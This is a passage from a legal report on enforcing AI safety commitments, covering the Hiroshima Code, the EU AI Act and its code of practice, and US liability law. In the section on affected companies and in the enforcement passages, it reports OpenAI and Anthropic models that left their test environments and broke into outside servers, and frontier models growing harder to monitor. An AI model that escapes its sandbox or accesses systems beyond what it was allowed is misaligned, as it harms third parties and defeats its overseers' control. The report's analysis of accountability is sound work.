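| Section 5 (FTC) | Probably fails, because the company can say that a test was not appropriate | Probably succeeds if the claim mattered to customers, but a first case may bring only an order |
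| EU directive | Fails, as neither firm nor verifiable | Succeeds if it is part of a code and the company told consumers that the code bound it |
| Securities law | Probably fails as aspirational | Can succeed if the company told investors and the test mattered to them |
| Contract | Weak, since the parties would argue over "appropriate" | Succeeds, though the customer must prove a loss unless the contract fixes a sum |
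| SB 53 | Hard to prove a breach | Succeeds if the promise is in the company's framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| Industry body | Could succeed if the body defined "appropriate" | Could succeed, once a body exists and has sanctions |

Every route that exists today can make the precise promise enforceable under some condition, but none can reliably do so for the vague one. The vague promise still has some force, because a company that had never tested any model for anything could hardly defend itself by citing the words "as appropriate". Only the industry body could make a vague promise enforceable after the company had made it, by supplying the missing standard.

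Another drawback of a precise promise is that a company can avoid all this by not making one. Every route in the table penalises a company for what it chose to say, so a developer that promised nothing faces much less risk from most of them than one that promised a great deal and fell slightly short. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring a framework, but largely lets the company decide how strict that framework is.

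### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 no court or regulator appeared to have penalised an AI developer for breaking a promise in any of these codes, although several authorities were investigating. New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in June for a coalition of 42 states, and Alabama's issued one in August over the Hugging Face hack. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the hack, then announced a subpoena on 30 September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball reports that by then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models.

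Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reports that the FTC's investigation became public one day after the Joint Commitment. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, which Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, links to recent safety incidents. Both companies were among those that had promised to police themselves, a promise the president had just welcomed.

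The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. To bring an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh, but it wouldn't have to show that the company had made a promise. A deception case would be the first real test of whether a safety commitment has legal force.

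Regulators have acted against allegedly false or unsupported claims about less powerful AI products. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The company accepted an order barring such claims unless it had tested them. A few months earlier Texas had settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries, and the state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to tell customers how it measures accuracy.

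## Who is liable for harm when a code is silent

If a regulator fines the company for skipping its test, the customer who relied on the model still gets no compensation. That requires a liability rule, which has to settle seven questions. The EU Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), settles most of them. American negligence law also settles them, though the details vary by state.

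| Question | New EU directive | Negligence law in a typical US state |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The maker of the product or of a defective component, and for foreign makers also the importer or EU representative | Anyone who owed a duty of care and broke it |
| Who can claim? | People, but not companies | People and companies |
| For what harm? | Death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data | Mainly injury and property damage, seldom purely financial loss |
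| Is fault necessary? | No, but the product must be defective | Yes |
| Who proves the cause? | The claimant, with help from several presumptions | The claimant |
| Which court? | Separate EU and national rules decide | Usually one where the company is based or the harm occurred |
| What limits apply? | No cap on damages; three years from discovery, and normally ten from when the product reached the market | Time limits of often two or three years; some states cap certain damages |

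The G7 answered none of these questions in the Hiroshima Code. It told organisations to comply with applicable law, which they already had to do.

The G7 code comes closest to offering a remedy in its preamble, where the G7 says companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Under the UN principles, a business that has harmed people's human rights should help remedy the harm. Governments that follow the OECD guidelines run offices called national contact points, which hear complaints about companies and offer mediation. The customer could complain to one of these offices, but the office couldn't order the company to pay.

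### Why the G7 left liability out

The G7 did not explain why its code omits liability, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The best-documented reason is that the drafters left implementation to each government, writing that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to the 11 actions. That sentence doesn't mention compensation, but governments that wanted freedom over how to implement testing presumably wanted the same freedom over damages.

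Compensation law is also national and varies widely. Even under the new EU directive, each member state decides how to calculate compensation and whether it covers pain and suffering. The inference that this variation discouraged the G7 is strong, because the European Commission later abandoned a separate AI liability law for lack of agreement even within the EU.

A third reason is that companies are not legally parties to agreements between states, but this only partly explains the silence. Governments have used treaties to make private companies pay for nuclear accidents and oil spills, by agreeing to put the same rules into their national laws. They couldn't have done this through a voluntary code, but they could have used one to ask companies to carry insurance or set up a claims procedure, and did not.

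The last reason, that clear liability would have deterred companies from endorsing the code, is entirely an inference. It is plausible because a company's lawyers would examine a text that assigned liability for accidents much more closely than one that encouraged good practice.

### What a code is worth in a negligence case

To win a negligence case, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A code mostly helps to show what the standard of care was.

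The classic American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In a storm off the New Jersey coast, two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, so the owner had followed the custom of the trade. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

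American courts still treat custom in roughly this way. Following the usual practice is evidence of care, and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither settles the case. The same should hold for a code. A company could run every test the G7 suggested and still be negligent, for instance if it sold a model to hospitals without warning them how often the model made mistakes.

The customer could argue that the company skipped a test that its own industry considers reasonable. The company's lawyers would reply that the code is voluntary and heavily qualified. They could add that signing a code doesn't make it a custom, and cite the low scores that Wang and colleagues gave for red-teaming as a sign that thorough testing is not yet normal. The customer's best answer would be *The T.J. Hooper*, in which the court held that a whole industry can be careless.

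A code could help most where a court has little else to judge a developer by. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely described him to a journalist as an accused embezzler. He lost in May 2025, partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI had an expert who testified that it led the industry in reducing such errors. A precise industry standard on factual errors, which the Hiroshima Code lacks, would have given him something to compare OpenAI with.

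Hand later expressed the standard of care as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Take the $10 million test from the earlier example, and suppose it would have cut the risk of a $500 million accident by three percentage points. The expected saving is 0.03 × 500 = $15 million, which is more than the test costs, so skipping it was negligent. (Courts rarely have such numbers, and juries usually hear only that they should ask what a reasonable person would have done.)

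With a 10% chance of exposure, the test was worth only $6 million to the company, which ignored the $15 million of harm to others. If the company expected to pay a share q of that harm, the test would be worth 6 + 15q million dollars to it, and it would run the test once q reached 4/15, or about 27%. Liability can change a company's decision without working perfectly, but not if it works only very rarely.

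### When a report becomes evidence

In American courts, a claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it, including those it publishes under a code. After Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security". That statement would help one of those organisations if it sued. It does not quite admit negligence, since security can fail despite reasonable care, but Anthropic would have to explain the difference to a jury.

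A cautious lawyer would advise the company to leave such sentences out next time, because the companies that describe their failures most frankly give claimants the most material. Leaving them out would weaken the codes, which depend heavily on companies describing their own failures.

American aviation law offers a partial solution. Congress has barred lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, but they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's published analysis of an incident out of evidence while leaving its logs and internal messages available to the court.

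### Injury suits against chatbot companies

The best-known American injury cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Their families rely mainly on negligence and product liability. If a chatbot is legally a product, product liability law can make the company pay without proof that it was careless.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January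 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in California in August 2025, is closer to the skipped-test example. The parents allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged the boy to seek help. OpenAI also described outside testing of GPT-4o in its answer to the OECD. It could present that answer as evidence of care, and the parents' lawyers could compare it with the company's internal records.

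Governments can sue as well. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In September 2026 the Attorney General also asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Personal liability would change who pays, and a chief executive who might have to pay would probably take more interest in whether a test had taken place.

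### Trading compliance for protection

Some lawmakers want to give companies a safe harbour, meaning protection from certain lawsuits in return for following a recognised standard. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018, which gives companies a defence against data breach suits if their security programmes reasonably conform to one of several established frameworks.

Two proposals from 2025 would have applied the idea to AI. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have made it harder to sue a developer over injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. In the US Senate, Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a model card and the model's design specification, and it would have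 had no protection if it had acted recklessly.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives companies a reason to comply that voluntary codes now lack. Suppose the company in the example expects $5 million in legal costs and damages, which a safe harbour would let it avoid by running the test. That would raise the test's value to the company from $6 million to $11 million, more than the $10 million it costs. A safe harbour would also make the risk of lawsuits more predictable, which matters most to small developers. Companies might also report their problems more frankly if a report could no longer be used to sue them.

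The main argument against a safe harbour is that customers who can't sue bear the harm themselves, although the company was better placed to prevent it and can more easily insure against it. A safe harbour also tempts companies to do only what the code requires. If tug owners in the 1920s had had a safe harbour based on a code that didn't mention radios, the owner of the T.J. Hooper would have won, and other owners would have had less reason to buy radios. And if the industry helped write the code, it would in effect be deciding when its own members can be sued.

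The Hiroshima Code would make a poor safe harbour because almost any company could say it had tested "as appropriate", and the OECD wouldn't check. A precise code with outside auditors would be a better basis. Even then, it would be safer only to presume that the company took reasonable care, and to let the customer overturn that presumption with evidence of a skipped test.

Lawmakers could also give victims another source of money. Since the late 1980s, most Americans injured by routine childhood vaccines have had to claim first from a federal fund financed by a tax on each dose. This system gave manufacturers strong protection from lawsuits, but it also let injured people get compensation without proving fault. Neither AI proposal included such a fund.

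### The EU's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability laws that would cover AI, but it later withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive. The directive would have helped individuals and businesses bring fault-based claims under national law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a provider's fault had caused the harm.

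The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission did not foresee an agreement and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach. American pressure may have played a part, as the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records, for instance, that the Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary.

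Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a strange reason to have no directive, because fault-based claims now depend on 27 national laws with no common rules for AI. Her argument better supports a regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country.

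The surviving law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the flaw in the untested model physically injured the customer, the customer would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company had skipped a test or been careless.

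The directive also helps the customer with proof, which is usually the hardest part of a case about AI. If the customer shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the customer shows that it is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions.

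A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. EU countries can remove this defence for certain types of product. The defence wouldn't help the company in the example, because the test it skipped would have found the flaw.

Voluntary codes have only a small role under the directive. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question creates a presumption of defectiveness, but breaking the Hiroshima Code doesn't. Following the code isn't a defence either. Courts must still consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents its product. A company that advertised independent testing of every model might therefore raise the level of safety the public is entitled to expect.

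The directive has two important gaps for users of AI, one of which concerns advice. The directive's drafters wrote that information is not a product, and in 2021, under the old law, the EU's highest court ruled that a wrong health tip didn't make a printed newspaper defective. A chatbot company will argue that its model's answers are information too. A claimant can reply that the software producing them is defective, citing the drafters' statement that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide, and the claimant seems to have the better argument where the harmful answer comes from a model flaw that affects many users.

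The other gap is financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. Such a client would have to rely on contract law or another national liability rule.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. EU countries must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A person usually can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may not yet have the new rights. The national statute is therefore the first thing to check.

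Models already on the market remain under the old 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes through an update. A developer that substantially modifies a model next year will probably bring it under the new rules, whatever the model is called.

### The companies that AI models broke into

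In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left their testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during evaluations. Suppose one of the affected companies spent $500,000 investigating the intrusion and checking its systems, then lost a large customer that had become nervous.

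The company could complain that the developer fell short of the Hiroshima Code, citing action 1, where the G7 says testing should take place in secure environments, and action 4, on sharing information about incidents. But the code gives the company no right to compensation, or even to be told about the intrusion. Anthropic says it notified all the affected parties, but the code didn't require it to.

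Negligence law is more promising, at least on the question of fault. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards it builds into released ones, and a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A court could well decide that a developer testing hacking abilities should first check whether the models are connected to the internet. Anthropic might blame the outside partner that built all four evaluations, but a court could hold both responsible.

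The company's claim might still fail because American courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove away their customers, because the leak hadn't injured the owners or damaged their property. The company would therefore need to argue that the intrusion damaged its systems or data. If the model had only accessed them without damaging them, the company would probably have to bear both the $500,000 and the lost business, unless another law allowed it to recover them.

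California's computer crime law might do so, because it lets the owner of a system recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But the access must have been "knowing", and a developer can argue that it never meant its model to leave the test. A state law in force since 1 January 2026 weakens one version of this argument. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant must still prove everything else, including the developer's knowledge where the law requires it.

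The first lawsuit over these incidents relies on both laws. It came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, rather than from Hugging Face. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, saying that OpenAI's unlawful and unfair practices forced the group to divert work and resources to the incident. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, it also alleges that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

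If LASST can prove what OpenAI knew, later claimants will find it much easier to show fault. But LASST is seeking an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, so even a complete victory would not pay Hugging Face's costs. Lotz reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

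The affected company could not recover anything under the new EU directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, data used for professional purposes, or property used exclusively for those purposes. The intrusions also happened before the directive applied, and a developer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Because the directive also covers products that a company makes for its own use, a developer that used an unreleased model commercially inside the EU might have put it into service, but a test in California wouldn't count.

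An individual could be better off. If a model under test destroyed someone's private photographs on a company's server, the directive would cover that kind of damage. The person would still have to show that the developer had put the model into service in the EU, and they couldn't claim for files they could restore from a backup at no cost.

These gaps have revived the argument about AI liability in Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large developers' experiments cause harm. When the European Parliament debated the issue on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability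 rules*).

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a reasonable answer to people who want more rules for developers, but it doesn't address compensation, because a fine under the AI Act wouldn't go to the company whose systems a model had entered. Stanciuc also reports that Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. To help a company like Hugging Face, any new law would have to let businesses claim compensation, cover the cost of responding to an intrusion, and apply to models not yet on sale.

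## How the EU AI Act and its code of practice differ from a voluntary code

The rulebook Kokalari had in mind is an EU regulation, so it applies directly to companies whether or not they sign it. Suppose the company that skipped its test plans releases a new model in the EU in January 2027, after training it with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It could avoid the Hiroshima Code by not endorsing it, but the AI Act would still apply because of what the model can do and where the company offers it.

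### When the Act applies to a model

To count as a general-purpose AI model, a model must show "significant generality". Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train it and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The example model was trained with 3,000 times that many operations.

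A company becomes a model's "provider" when it first makes the model available in the EU under its own name, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. It can also become the provider by using the model only internally, if that use is essential to a product it offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Companies based outside the EU have the same duties as those based inside it, and must also appoint an EU representative.

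Customers who adapt the model rarely become providers. The Commission treats them as providers only if adapting it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which here would mean more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, roughly those that match the most advanced models in ability and could cause large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in mid-2026, did not change this threshold. If the company trained its model at a steady pace over 100 days, the model crossed the threshold on the fourth day.

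Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice will usually be due long before release. The Hiroshima Code does not require a company to tell any government that a model exists.

The company may argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak argument does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. OpenAI decided for itself in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, whereas under the Act a company with a model above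 the threshold has to persuade the Commission that the extra duties should not apply.

### What articles 53 and 55 require

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains four duties for every provider:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it and the results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
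- have a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

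These subjects are nearly the same as in actions 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the Hiroshima Code. The Act uses "shall", but much of its wording is still loose. Lawyers could dispute what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity or "state of the art" testing, just as they could dispute "as appropriate" in the Hiroshima Code. Under the voluntary code, the company decides whether its own testing was good enough, while under the Act the Commission decides, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice.

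### What the AI Office can demand, inspect and order

National regulators enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its AI Office does this work and calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those discussions fail, the Office can use formal powers.

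**Information.** The Commission can request the company's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that falsely tells the OECD that it tests every model before release risks removal from a web page, but if it gives the same answer to a formal request from the Commission, it risks a fine even if nobody proves any other violation.

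**Access.** If documents aren't enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Article 92* mentions access to source code. The European Commission adopted more detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July, less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began. The Commission may ask for the model's weights and every level of access the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Under the Joint Commitment, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

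The European Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 93* also lets it request measures to comply with article 53 and article 54 (on representatives), but oddly omits article 55 (on systemic risk). To require a company to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't need an evaluation to fine a company for skipping a safety test, but ordering the company to fix the danger takes longer.

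In urgent cases, when a company appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

During talks with the Office, a provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make that offer binding by decision. This is the most direct way in any of these instruments to turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it is open only to providers of models with systemic risk, and only during those talks.

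### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover was €20 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. Above a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is 3% of turnover.

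The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would cap a 2026 fine at about $138 million, however much the company earned in 2026.

To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the amount proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Before deciding, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

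The Commission has five years from the infringement to act. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further draft from October that lists six such steps.

These fines are large enough to change the company's decision in the earlier example, where it skipped a $10 million test because the test was worth only $6 million to it. A 0.7% chance of a €600 million fine would make up the $4 million difference, treating a euro as a dollar. The Commission may never impose the maximum, but a fine a tenth as large would still be enough if its chance were about 7%. California's $1 million penalty would be too small even if it were certain.

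### Enforcement since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the Commission could only engage informally with providers until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have an extra year to meet all the model duties, including the training-data summary.

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the break-ins. The first formal requests for information, on 24 August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Mätzler,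 whose firm represents providers, writes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about article 55.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

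By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, since four months is a short time for an EU investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

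### The code of practice as a middle form

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the EU code of practice, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Companies choose whether to sign, but the duties the code covers are law either way. The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter contains the promises already described. The safety and security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk.

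A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, as at Seoul, and to assess at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation.

A company that signs the code also promises to give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release, with its evaluation results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Independent outside evaluators should normally take part in the evaluations, but the company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

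The EU code of practice sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Hiroshima Code does not. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

The company that skipped its test would therefore have to leave an obvious gap in its report to the AI Office or lie about the test. But each company still defines the level of risk it will accept, a weakness the code shares with the Seoul commitments. The Office can challenge a lax definition, which nobody had the authority to do under the Seoul commitments.

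Under articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a provider "may rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't prove compliance. Only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that the provider complies. The AI Office at first treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, but this leniency ended in August 2026.

Most leading Western developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The reasons that companies gave in July 2025 varied:

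| Company | What it signed | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All three chapters | It hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared that the code and the Act would slow AI in Europe |
| xAI | Safety and security only | It supported AI safety, but found other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach |
| Meta | Nothing | The code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

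Meta was still the notable exception when the rules became enforceable, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

If Meta is right that the code demands more than the law, it has a fair reason not to sign. But it must still comply with articles 53 and 55. A provider outside the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why they are adequate. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for all the obligations the code covers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggests comparing the company's measures with those in the code and explaining any gaps. Euronews (2025) reported that companies that don't sign can also expect more scrutiny.

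In effect, the code is the default standard for what counts as "adequate" under the AI Act. It therefore influences even companies that rejected it, which no voluntary code does without a law behind it.

### The three texts compared

| | Hiroshima Code | EU code of practice | EU AI Act (model rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | G7 governments, 2023 | Independent experts, endorsed by the Commission, 2025 | European Parliament and EU governments, 2024; amended 2026 |
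| Addressees | Any organisation developing the most advanced AI | Providers that choose to sign | Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Precision | Low | Fairly high, with some deadlines in days | Numerical thresholds, but general duties |
| Evidence required | None, though companies can answer the OECD's questionnaire | Documentation for every model; a safety framework and model reports for the most capable | Technical documentation and a public data summary; more on request |
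| Supervisor | None | AI Office | AI Office |
| Sanction | None in the code | None of its own, but breaking it may reveal a breach of the Act | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |
| Compensation for victims | None | None | None of its own |
| Countries covered | Any, if a company there endorses it | EU | EU, wherever the developer is based |
| Ease of amendment | The G7 governments must agree | Experts redraft and the Commission approves | New legislation, though the Commission can change the computing threshold |

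Like the voluntary codes, the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so a customer harmed by an untested model can't sue for damages under it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does give anyone harmed by a violation a right to compensation from the company responsible.

The customer therefore has to seek compensation under another law, such as product liability or national negligence law. A breach of the AI Act may still help the claim, because it could trigger the product liability directive's presumption of a defect, and in some countries breaking a law meant to protect people is itself a ground for damages. EU law also lets approved consumer groups bring joint actions over violations of the Act, but they too would need a right to compensation under another law.

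A business that builds on the model is in a slightly better position. It can lodge a formal complaint that the model's provider has broken articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the business before closing them without a fine. But the business gets no damages either.

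### A treaty that binds states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, also has an international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it the day it opened, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. A country must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it. The convention enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

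The convention binds states rather than companies. A state that ratifies it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people have effective remedies when AI violates their rights. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks in some other way. The customer could not rely on the convention in a suit against the company unless their own country had passed a law to carry it out. The convention contains no computing threshold, list of tests or fines. It is legally binding, unlike the Hiroshima Code, but in places it is even less precise.

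### Is a binding law worth the trouble?

The first argument for binding rules is that they help regulators get accurate information. The Commission can ask OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins and punish a misleading answer to a formal request, which nobody can do under the Hiroshima Code. A law also covers companies that would never sign a code.

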